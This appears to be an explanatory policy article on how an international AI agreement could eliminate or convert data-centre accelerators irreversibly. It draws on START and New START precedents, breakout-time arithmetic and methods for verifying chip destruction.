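# Destroying AI chips or converting data centres: which hardware steps in an AI agreement could not be undone

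## The hardware in an AI data centre and what makes a step irreversible

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Training creates or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both require an enormous amount of arithmetic. Data centres do it on accelerators, which are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that handle this kind of arithmetic far faster than an ordinary computer chip.

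Proposals to limit AI by international agreement often start from these machines. Frontier models take thousands of accelerators, which are expensive and have few other uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say states could check one another's compliance only because of this. Under such an agreement, a state might destroy its accelerators, take apart the links between them, lock the chips in a warehouse, assign them to permitted work or close the buildings. No AI agreement in force requires any of these steps, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Evidence on how the steps would work therefore comes from draft treaties, industry data and arms control.

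### From the processor to the substation

An accelerator combines a processor, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. A factory step called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit.

The processor accounts for a small part of an accelerator's component cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of that cost and the processor 13%. Memory's share was 52% at the start of 2024. The estimate covers chips by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and memory's share stays above half even under the assumptions that lower it most. A party that wanted to replace its accelerators would therefore have to obtain memory as well as processors.

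Accelerators sit in servers, together with ordinary processors, storage and network cards, and the servers stand in racks. An Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, on about half a square metre of floor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Designers pack the chips this closely, despite the heat, because the chips have to exchange data quickly and short distances help.

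The interconnect carries that data. Within a rack, it consists mostly of short copper links and switches. Between racks, it consists of more switches, optical parts and fibre. It joins the accelerators into a cluster that can work on a single job. Training a large model depends heavily on the interconnect because thousands of accelerators must keep combining their partial results. Inference depends on it less because one copy of a model often fits on a single server or rack.

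The building that houses this hardware also contains systems for cooling and power. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, absorbs their heat and transfers it to water. Outdoor chillers or cooling towers then release the heat into the air. Power comes through a substation, sometimes from gas turbines on the site, and diesel generators provide backup if the supply fails.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that the computing equipment itself can draw. Servers and network account for $26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt site, including running costs. Epoch AI puts that total at $8.5 billion a year and multiplies the price of servers by 0.24 to get their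 yearly cost. The servers are therefore worth about $21 billion (60% of $8.5 billion, divided by 0.24), which leaves about $5 billion for the network.

| Layer | Rough share of cost |
|---|---|
| **Within one accelerator (component cost, end of 2025)** | |
| High-bandwidth memory | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 15% |
| Processor | 13% |
| Substrate, power delivery and other parts | 10% |
| **Within the whole data centre (capital cost)** | |
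| Servers, including their accelerators | 56% |
| Network between servers | 12% |
| Building, cooling, power supply and land | 32% |

The broker Bernstein reached a similar result by a different method. It estimates that a data centre costs $35 billion per gigawatt, with 39% going to GPUs, 13% to networking and close to a third to mechanical and electrical systems, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's figure is much higher, at $50–60 billion, though Bernstein thinks Nvidia had later and more expensive hardware in mind. Bernstein also calculates that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the cost of a data centre. Accelerators therefore sell for well above what they cost to make, and a state whose own companies produce them could replace them for well below the market price.

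### Why an agreement would want steps that survive withdrawal

A treaty binds only its current parties, and arms control treaties commonly let a party leave after a period of notice. Withdrawal ends the legal duty but does not restore destroyed hardware.

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows that destroying weapons can leave a country able to build new ones. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. When the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, those missiles were gone, but it still had the designs, factories and engineers to make others. On 18 August, sixteen days later, the Pentagon test-flew a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden. One test flight does not amount to a deployed force, so how long it took to undo the treaty depends on what counts as undoing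 it.

Hardware steps in an AI agreement would be irreversible in the same qualified sense. A shredded accelerator will never run again, but its owner can buy another as long as someone still makes them. A negotiator therefore learns very little from whether a step is called "irreversible" or "reversible", and would learn more from three measurements.

- **Reversal time** is the time a party needs to regain the capacity it gave up, counted from the day it decides to do so. That day may come well before the day it gives notice of withdrawal.
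- **Reversal cost** is the money it must spend to get there.
- **Visibility** is how early in that period other parties would notice.

Cost is probably the weakest of the three barriers, at least for a rich state. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government that believed its security was at stake could find that much money, but it could not as easily make up for months of delay if the factories that make memory or do advanced packaging had no spare capacity.

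Reversal time and visibility together determine whether breakout can succeed. Breakout is a party's move, open or secret, to regain a forbidden capability faster than the others can respond. Write *T* for the reversal time, *D* for the delay before the others notice, and *R* for the time they then need to respond, whether by sanctions, by rebuilding their own capacity or by force. Breakout succeeds if

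*T* < *D* + *R*.

If, for example, a party needs twelve months to rebuild, and the other parties take two months to notice and another six to respond, they have four months to spare. If the party had instead stored its chips in a warehouse next to the empty racks and needed only one month to rebuild, the others would be too late even if they noticed on the first day.

Under the inequality, detection a month earlier helps as much as an extra month of reversal time, so a negotiator who cannot get destruction may be able to make up some of the difference with inspectors. But detection cannot come earlier than the first day, and once *D* is zero, only a longer reversal time or a quicker response will help.

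The outermost layers of a data centre are much harder to hide than the inner ones. Epoch AI finds large sites on satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substations, and it estimates a site's IT power from the number and size of the cooling units. It believes 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Satellite images also show land clearing and roof building, so if a party demolished its data centres and then started to rebuild, the others would have plenty of warning.

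The method still has gaps. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of accelerators but have no obvious cooling fans outside, and sites below 100 megawatts (MW) are more likely to escape notice. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Intelligence services and inspectors should do better than a research institute with commercial images, but satellite images show only the outside of a building, and a hall without accelerators has the same chillers and substation as a full one. Thermal images can show whether a site is running, but they would reveal a restart only after the chips had been reinstalled. Accelerators are the most expensive part of a data centre and the part that a party could move with the least outward sign. Only somebody inside the building or at its gate could be relied on to notice early.

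### The model site

An imagined data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents lets us compare the steps in months and dollars. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, an Nvidia accelerator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates the number of H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 2 × 10¹⁵) and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so about 43,500 of them would also make up the model site. The unit measures only arithmetic capacity, so 100,000 H100s in crates count the same as 100,000 in a working cluster, which is a weakness if a treaty uses the unit to set limits.

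The model site is about as large as the leading data centres of mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that those had about 100,000 H100-equivalents and that xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly that number. The largest site by computing capacity is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the model site. Customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, enough for 150 model sites.

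**The chips cost about $3 billion.** Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, which is $31,250 each and $3.1 billion for the model site's 100,000. CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists a new H100 at almost the same price, about $31,000, in the last quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a recovery in rental prices, although many analysts had expected the chip to lose value quickly once its successors arrived. Demand was stronger than they expected. Complete servers cost more than loose chips. At CloudZero's typical price of $285,000 for a server with eight H100s, the site's 12,500 servers cost about $3.6 billion.

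A party that rebuilt today would probably buy newer chips instead of H100s. Colossus 2, which uses newer chips, needs about 85 MW of IT power for every 100,000 H100-equivalents. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt, 85 MW of capacity would cost about $2.2 billion, including the network.

**The site draws 150 to 180 MW.** SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculated in 2024 that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 150 MW and consumes 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 180 MW. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for switches and other IT equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. This gives 171 MW for the model site, of which the IT equipment takes 122 MW. The figure is only approximate for an H100 site because Epoch AI derived the first two factors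 from newer Nvidia systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips, at about 300 MW and $7 billion of hardware, so 100,000 chips would correspond to about 150 MW and $3.5 billion.

The building and its power supply cost about $1.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt and 122 MW of IT power.

At half its peak rate, the model site performs about 10²⁰ operations per second. Training Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the site would complete in 58 days. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit the site would pass in less than three hours.

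Reversal time depends on which capability a party wants to regain. A thousand H100s, one per cent of the model site, would need only twelve days to cross the same limit. A party that had destroyed everything could therefore break the ban after buying a thousand accelerators for about $31 million, without replacing all 100,000. Training another Grok 4 on that thousand would take about sixteen years. A clause that relies on a long reversal time has to state which of these capabilities it is meant to delay.

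## How strategic arms treaties told elimination from conversion

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons, and both relied heavily on counting launchers: missile silos, the vehicles that carry and fire mobile missiles, submarine launch tubes, and heavy bombers. Each side had to reduce its launchers to meet the limits, so the negotiators had to decide when a launcher stopped counting.

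Strategic arms treaties let a party either eliminate a launcher, leaving nothing that could work as one, or convert it, so that it still existed but could no longer fire or drop a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement would need the same distinction for accelerators. New START is a useful precedent because the United States and Russia disagreed about what counted as a conversion, and because it has since expired.

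### What START I demanded

Under START I, a launcher generally counted as loaded until its owner destroyed it. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, explains that the rules treated most silos and all submarine tubes as always containing a missile. An empty silo therefore counted against its owner's limit as much as a full one.

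*The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes some odd results of this rule. The United States had emptied 50 silos of Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and another 50 of Minuteman missiles by 2008, but all 100 still counted because it never destroyed them. It also refitted four Trident submarines to carry cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place, so each still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. The four submarines therefore added 768 warheads that were not on board to the US total, out of a permitted 6,000. The rule put a party at a disadvantage if it had disarmed its launchers without destroying them, but it meant the two sides did not have to argue about whether an empty launcher would stay empty.

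*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, the American commentary on the procedures, describes how a silo was eliminated to remove it from the count. The owner first moved all missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away, to make satellite images easier to interpret. It then removed or destroyed the door and either dug out the silo to a depth of eight metres or blew it up to a depth of six. It had to finish this work within 180 days, then leave the hole visible for another 90 before filling it with earth. The other side had no right to send inspectors, because satellites could follow the whole process.

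Mobile missiles needed closer attention. Inspectors measured each missile, read its serial number, then watched the owner burn or blow up the rocket stages and crush, cut or explode the nozzles and casings. Inspectors would have to treat AI accelerators similarly, checking serial numbers and watching the chips being shredded, because one H100 looks like another.

Much of the detail concerns where to cut. The owner of a heavy bomber had to sever its tail "at a location obviously not an assembly joint". An assembly joint is where the factory fastened two parts together, so mechanics could refasten them there. After the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-23 missile launchers under the earlier INF Treaty, it welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. START I therefore required the owner of a road-mobile launcher to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis and forbade reattaching the pieces.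 The owner could still use the shortened vehicle for other work, which the Soviet side wanted for economic reasons.

Almost everything in a data centre comes apart at an assembly joint. During ordinary repairs, technicians slide servers out of racks, remove accelerator boards from servers and unplug cables from switches. If a clause only required the owner to separate these parts, the owner could put them all back together. Cutting through the accelerator itself would make it unfit for reassembly.

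The deadlines also closed a loophole. A bomber left the count as soon as its tail came off, and the owner then had 60 days to finish destroying it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* explains that without this limit, a side could have built up a large number of aircraft that no longer counted but were not fully destroyed. The same problem would arise at the model site if its 100,000 accelerators left the count when they left their racks, then waited months to be shredded.

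START I's elimination rules had large gaps, some of them deliberate. Before destroying a mobile missile, the owner had to remove its re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, and could keep them. A party that destroyed a silo could keep the missile from it. In general, the owner had to destroy only the parts listed in the procedures and could salvage the rest. Anyone drafting a similar list for AI accelerators will have to decide whether to include the memory, which costs far more than the processor.

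### New START's shorter menu

Russia had complained about the cost of these procedures, and both governments wanted cheaper ones. The Congressional Research Service, which compares the two treaties launcher by launcher, calls the new rules "far less demanding".

| Launcher | Elimination under START I | Elimination under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Dig out to 8 metres or blow up to 6 metres | The same, or fill with debris, earth or gravel, or use another method |
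| Road-mobile launcher | Cut off the mechanism that raises the missile and cut it in two; shorten the chassis | Cut off the mechanism; repaint the chassis if it stays in use at a declared site |
| Submarine tubes | Cut out the whole missile section, or the tubes and the hull around them | Remove the hatches, the fairings over them and any gas generators |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |

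The rules changed most for submarines. Under START I, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States essentially had to destroy a submarine to remove its missile tubes from the count. Under New START, the tubes and the missile section could stay in place. A submarine could carry both disabled and working tubes, provided that its owner showed the other side once how to tell them apart.

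The two governments accepted looser rules partly because they worried less about cheating. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2019 Russia was adding fewer than ten, so it had little prospect of building up a secret reserve. After 15 years of inspections under START I, the United States also had a good idea of how many mobile missiles Russia had. This reasoning does not apply to AI chips, because customers already own millions of them and no inspectorate has counted them.

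For conversion, the New START Protocol let a party alter its launchers by "rendering" them incapable of launching the missiles that the treaty limited. For submarine tubes, it offered a choice of procedures:

- **Alter the tube.** "The height or diameter of the launcher shall be reduced" until the tube can no longer hold the smallest submarine-launched missile that the party deploys.
- **Remove critical components.** The party takes out equipment without which the tube cannot launch a missile, such as the gas generator, which produces the pressure that ejects it.
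- **Use another method.** The party develops its own procedure for making the tube incapable of a launch.

Any one of these changes was enough, but some would take much longer to reverse than others. A shipyard would have to rebuild a narrowed tube to restore it, while a missing gas generator would only need to be replaced.

The Protocol also required a party to carry out its conversions so that the other party "can confirm the results". If the results were ambiguous, the converting party had to give a demonstration. The text did not specify what would happen if the demonstration failed to convince the other party.

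### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52 bombers

Both countries had until 5 February 2018 to come down to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The United States met the limits partly by converting 56 Trident tubes (four of the 24 on each of its 14 ballistic-missile submarines) and 41 B-52H bombers. These 97 items equalled 12% of the limit of 800.

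In February 2018, Russia announced that it had met its own limits but said it could not confirm that the converted American launchers and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. By 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, Russia's ambassador in Washington was saying that Russia would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with the complaint.

On the submarines, the United States reportedly removed the gas generators and bolted the tubes shut. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, describe the closure as a steel cover over the top of the tube. Russia objected that a crew could easily take the cover off and that it kept inspectors from seeing whether the tube could still hold or launch a missile. The United States would not let Russian inspectors check that it had removed parts from inside the tubes.

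The United States replied that New START did not require a conversion to be irreversible. If Russia feared that the United States might reopen the tubes, it could use its inspection rights to check them as long as the treaty was in force.

The United States had a good case on the wording of the rules, which listed removing components among the permitted methods and let each party choose any of them. The Congressional Research Service also reads the rules as giving the other side at most a demonstration, with no right to reject the method. Russia held that a converted launcher left the count only once Russia had accepted the procedure.

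Russia's stronger argument was that the treaty required that it be able to confirm the results. An inspector who sees a steel cover can confirm only that the cover is there. And if the crew could unbolt the cover and refit the generator, the tube was much like an empty launcher, which New START still counted towards its limit of 800. Vaddi and Acton believe that the United States chose its method in good faith, but would probably have made the same complaint if Russia had done the converting.

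The complaint raised two problems that negotiators can address separately. Inspectors could not see what the United States had done, which it could have fixed by opening the tubes. The work was also easy to undo, and more access would not have changed that. Vaddi and Acton propose a remedy for both. When the United States refitted the four Trident submarines for cruise missiles, it reduced the length and diameter of their tubes, and Russia acknowledged that this verifiably prevented them from launching ballistic missiles. Vaddi and Acton argue that a new treaty should make this the standard, let inspectors look into the tubes from above, and require the United States to redo the 56 disputed tubes if it still wanted them out of the count.

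The B-52H had no such remedy. The United States cut the circuits that arm nuclear weapons and removed the switches that prepare them for arming. It refused to remove the attachment points for nuclear weapons because the bombers also use them for conventional weapons. Inspectors had little to measure, because a bomber that can carry a conventional missile needs only some wiring and electronics to carry a nuclear one.

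Russia asked the United States to base its converted B-52H bombers at airfields without nuclear weapons equipment, and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton take the request as a tacit admission that no technical fix would satisfy Russia. But Russia had already accepted the B-1B bomber as non-nuclear, partly because the United States based it separately from its nuclear bombers. When two uses share hardware, location and observed behaviour may be the only evidence that distinguishes them. An accelerator that runs permitted inference one day and forbidden training the next is closer to the B-52H than to a submarine tube.

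### After the treaty expired

The American reply had depended on inspections, but both sides halted these in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American actions over the war in Ukraine, although it said it would keep to the numerical limits. For almost six years, until the treaty ended, Russia therefore could not use the right to inspect that was supposed to make up for the conversions being reversible.

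New START expired on 5 February 2026. *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, published that day by the military news site TWZ, mentions reports of talks about a voluntary commitment to the old limits. President Trump wrote that he wanted a new treaty instead, and his press secretary said she knew of no temporary agreement. TWZ also said it was unclear how anyone would check a voluntary limit without inspections.

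Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the B-52s, soon announced that it could make the entire fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that 30 of the 76 aircraft are conventional-only. Russia had counted 41 conversions in 2018, and retired aircraft may explain the difference.

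A 2018 Russian letter published by the *Wall Street Journal* shows how little the Air Force would have to put back. According to the letter, technicians had removed a switch and a connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, taken off some connectors and capped the loose wires. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, thought the Air Force could probably restore the aircraft "without much difficulty" because the wiring was probably still in place. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected it to cost "a great deal of money". Neither gave a figure. In December 2024, Congress had authorised the Air Force to restore the bombers once the treaty ended, but TWZ notes that the provision did not require the work or indicate how much time or money it would take.

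Congress had gone further on the submarines. The budget law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class submarine tubes so that they could accept additional missiles. The law barred the Pentagon from committing the money before 1 March 2026, about three weeks after the treaty's last day. If the sum covered all 56 tubes, it would come to about $1.1 million each, although the final cost may well differ. It is less clear how long the work would take. On the day the treaty expired, TWZ could not say how much effort the tubes would need.

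Reopened launch tubes are useless without missiles to put in them. New START limited deployed missiles but not stored ones, so the speed of a real expansion would depend on how many spare Tridents the Navy had and how soon it could load them. Similarly, if an AI site has kept its building, power supply and racks but not its accelerators, the time needed for reversal depends on whichever missing part takes longest to get.

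The money and the legal authority show that the United States had prepared to reverse its conversions, but not that it had done so, although some press accounts have treated additional missiles as a fact. On 5 February, TWZ listed putting more Tridents on submarines among the steps the United States might now take. In its later report, it wrote that the government had announced no specific plans to enlarge the arsenal. Neither report describes a submarine that has gone to sea with a missile in a reopened tube.

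The options that TWZ listed on the day the treaty expired also show which reductions had lasted. The United States could reopen the closed tubes, rewire the B-52s, put more warheads on existing missiles or build new weapons. TWZ did not list digging out the destroyed silos or rebuilding the narrowed tubes on the four cruise-missile submarines. Such work may be possible, but a government that wants more launchers quickly has easier ways to get them.

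### A test for AI hardware

The two treaties suggest four questions to ask of any step that a party offers to take with its accelerators, interconnect or buildings.

1. **What can the object no longer do, and why?** "The tube is too narrow for the missile" is a good answer because it names a physical obstacle. "The owner has assigned the cluster to medical research" names only an intention. If the obstacle is a missing part, the next thing to establish is whether the owner can refit it at an assembly joint.

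2. **Can the other parties see the obstacle for themselves?** Russian inspectors could see the steel covers, but the parts whose removal disabled the tubes were underneath. A company might likewise show inspectors a sealed server and refuse to open it, perhaps with good reason, because the inside would reveal trade secrets. The parties should settle this before they agree on the procedure. New START left it until after the United States had converted its tubes.

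3. **What would the owner need to undo the step, and where is it now?** The answer should come as a reversal time and a reversal cost. For the Trident tubes, a budget line gives a hint of the cost, while the time is unclear. For the bombers, the public record has no firm figure for either. Negotiators could have asked for estimates before they put these methods in the treaty. The answer also depends on what becomes of the removed parts. A gas generator on a shelf at the submarine base and one that the owner has melted down leave the same gap in the tube, but they imply different reversal times.

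4. **What would still hold if the inspectors left tomorrow?** A silo that the owner has dug out stays dug out. A bolted tube stays closed only until somebody decides to open it. Iran's stored centrifuges, which remained whole under international monitoring, raised the same difficulty.

A step can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If an owner cut the power cables to a hall of accelerators in front of inspectors, they would be sure that the machines had stopped. But an electrician could replace the cables, so the step would do badly on the third and fourth questions. If an owner shredded its chips in private, the step would be permanent, but nobody else could know how many it had shredded.

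The fourth question matters most for a conversion, because *D*, the detection delay in the breakout inequality *T* < *D* + *R*, grows when inspectors leave. Suppose the owner of the model site has converted it to permitted work and could convert it back in three months, and the other parties need two months to respond. If inspectors would notice the change within two weeks, *D* + *R* is two and a half months and the breakout narrowly fails. If the inspectors leave and the other parties need four months to detect the change by other means, *D* + *R* rises to six months and the breakout succeeds, even though the hardware is the same.

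The departure of inspectors is a warning, and the parties could agree in advance to respond as soon as it happens, without waiting for proof of a violation. The history of New START suggests that this would be hard to carry out. Inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume because of a dispute over the war in Ukraine, and neither event showed that anyone had reopened a converted launch tube. Governments are reluctant to impose sanctions or begin a costly build-up on such evidence.

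An AI agreement could also follow START I's counting rule and count each accelerator against its owner's limit until the owner destroys it, whatever work it is doing. A party would then gain nothing in the count by promising to use it differently. The model site would count in full even if it ran only weather forecasts. Owners would object, as the United States might have done over its 768 absent warheads, and negotiators would probably have to allow some conversions to get an agreement. They could still give less credit for a conversion than for destruction, and base the difference on how quickly the owner could reverse the conversion once inspections had stopped.

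## Destroying the accelerators and proving it

If an AI agreement gave the most credit for destroyed accelerators, the other parties would need to know that the owner had destroyed the chips it presented and had not hidden others. Inspectors can confirm the destruction by watching it. Ruling out hidden chips depends on the owner's declaration, which is much harder to check.

No inspectorate is publicly known to have tried to verify the destruction of accelerators. The best guides are a draft treaty, the American standard for destroying data storage devices, and the trade in used and broken accelerators, which shows how much damage a chip can survive.

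### From the declaration to the certificate

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) begins with a register of chip clusters. Each party would have 120 days to list every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, giving the location, type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnect. It would send the list to an international technical body and update it at least every 90 days.

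Inspectors would then compare the register with records that the owner did not write. Scher and colleagues suggest using the previous few years' sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Production records can set an upper limit, because companies cannot sell more accelerators than packaging plants have assembled. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the best thing to count. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, report that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97% of HBM production, so inspectors could estimate the world's stock of modern accelerators largely from these three companies' shipping records. They would have to allow for memory not yet built into accelerators, because Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American export controls took effect.

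A sales record names the first buyer, who may have passed the chips on. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* mentions that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to route servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. If these were eight-chip H100 servers at $285,000 each, $2.5 billion would have bought about 70,000 accelerators, or 70% of the number at the model site.

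Inspectors must be able to account for every chip between the declaration and the destruction. Under the MIRI draft, a party must give 14 days' notice before it moves any accelerators, get the technical body's approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. At a large site, the owner could leave the servers in their racks until the day it destroys them. The building already has guards, and inspectors may find it easier to confirm what a chip is while it still runs.

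The draft also counts broken, defective and surplus chips as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction, and it bars parties from destroying chips without oversight. Otherwise, an owner that had hidden 5,000 accelerators could claim to have shredded them last year, and inspectors would have no way to tell. Under the MIRI rule, the owner must still account for all 5,000. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has nearly the same rule but requires an international agency to issue the certification itself. In the later version, the technical body only coordinates certification, which leaves more room for American and Chinese inspectors to verify the destruction themselves.

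Before a chip is shredded, inspectors need to confirm that it is the one listed in the register. A serial number on a label is weak evidence because someone can move the label. A better check is to run the chip in its server, read its identity electronically and time it on a known calculation, which an older model could not complete as fast as an H100.

Inspectors would need a laboratory to examine chips that will not run. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how the company took a memory package out of a recent Nvidia accelerator and studied it by X-raying it, cutting through it and removing its layers. Cutting ruins the sample, but that hardly matters if the owner is about to destroy the chip.

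Laboratory work is slow, so inspectors would test a random sample of packages. If a fraction *f* of the packages are fakes, a sample of *n* misses all of them with probability of about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% fakes, which is 1,000 accelerators at the model site, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. To have the same chance of finding at least one of 100 fakes, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 packages.

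The last step is a certificate of destruction. MIRI's draft requires one but leaves its contents, and the approved methods of destruction, to an annex that nobody has written. Companies that dispose of old hard drives already use something similar. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2014), an earlier edition of the American standard, includes a sample certificate. Blancco, which sells data-erasure software, lists the manufacturer, model, serial number, method and technique among the main entries for the current edition. A treaty certificate would also need the matching register entry, the names of the witnesses from each side, and a record of what happened to the fragments.

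### How much damage is enough

Switching off an accelerator does not damage it. The earlier version of the MIRI draft requires a party to switch off hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and requires continual checks that the hardware stays off. Inspectors would not need to keep checking a shredded chip.

Taking accelerators out of their servers does little more to prevent their reuse. Hackaday's *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop* (2026) describes a hobbyist who used an adapter board to run an old Nvidia V100 server module in a home computer. The module has no video output and does not fit an ordinary slot, yet the project cost only about £200. Businesses reuse parts on a larger scale. Electronics360's *Data centers and the new recycling economy* (2026) describes a growing market for reusing processors and memory from AI data centres in other machines. Meta reuses ordinary memory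 modules from its retired servers, according to BGR's *Meta Is Taking On The RAM Crisis*. The word "decommissioned" would therefore be dangerous in a treaty, because a decommissioned part may be back in use within weeks.

A broken accelerator may also be worth repairing. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found around a dozen small companies in China that repair Nvidia accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell there. Repairs include fixing faults in the circuit board and memory and replacing broken parts. One company said it could repair up to 500 accelerators a month and another up to 200, which together would be up to 8,400 a year, or about 8% of the number at the model site.

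One of the shops charges $1,400 to $2,800 for a repair, while a new H100 costs about $31,000. A broken H100 with an undamaged processor could therefore be worth most of the price of a working one. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy up broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. That price would probably have to be far higher than scrap value.

Even if nobody can repair the accelerator, its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be useful in another one. According to a report by *The Information*, summarised by TechRadar, smugglers attach HBM to cheap processors to get it past export controls, and workshops in Shenzhen then remove the memory and sell it. A broker put the price of one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, at about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier.

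The evidence has two weaknesses. It comes mostly from anonymous dealers and includes no figures for volumes or failure rates, although heat reportedly ruins many stacks. Some of the packages were also designed to come apart easily. Grunewald and Akula describe an earlier scheme in which companies attached the memory only loosely. Nvidia has no reason to make its accelerators easy to strip. The president of Faraday, a Taiwanese chip designer that denied breaking export rules in that case, said it was impossible to recover HBM by desoldering it. But the Russian technology site iXBT, in *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), reports that brokers also sell chips, apparently memory, taken from old Nvidia accelerators.

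A drafter should assume that some of the memory in an intact package is recoverable. An H100 has five working stacks, so the model site has 500,000. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight, so the salvaged stacks would be enough for 62,500 of those chips if every stack survived and fitted the new design. Real losses would be heavy, but a state that could make processors but not memory would still gain the part it lacked. The MIRI draft is stricter than START I on salvage and bans the salvage and resale of components unless the technical body expressly allows them.

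### Shredding or switching off for good

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current edition of a US standard for destroying electronic media, issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of the guidelines defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, lists the physical methods as melting, pulverising, disintegrating, incinerating and shredding. A device counts as destroyed only if laboratory techniques could not recover the data.

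The standard's methods would suit accelerators, but its test would not, because it protects data, whereas an AI agreement would need to end the chip's ability to compute. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off. BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, which covers the older edition, lists removing the power as one of the accepted ways to clear this type of memory. An accelerator could therefore pass that part of the standard and still work when the power came back on. A treaty annex could keep NIST's phrase about effort but apply it to the chip instead of the data, so that a chip counted as destroyed once nobody could feasibly restore its processor or reuse its memory.

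A memory stack measures roughly a centimetre on each side, so a shredder that produced pieces of two or three centimetres could let some stacks through whole. The annex should set a maximum fragment size well below that of a stack. Crushing would crack the brittle silicon, but a crushed package can hide an undamaged stack, so inspectors would need X-rays to be sure.

Blancco explains that the current standard separates verification, which confirms that the operation was completed, from validation, which confirms that it worked. For accelerators, an inspector could verify the operation by watching a numbered package enter the machine. To validate the result, the inspector would search a sample of the fragments for anything large enough to reuse and weigh the output to check that nothing was missing.

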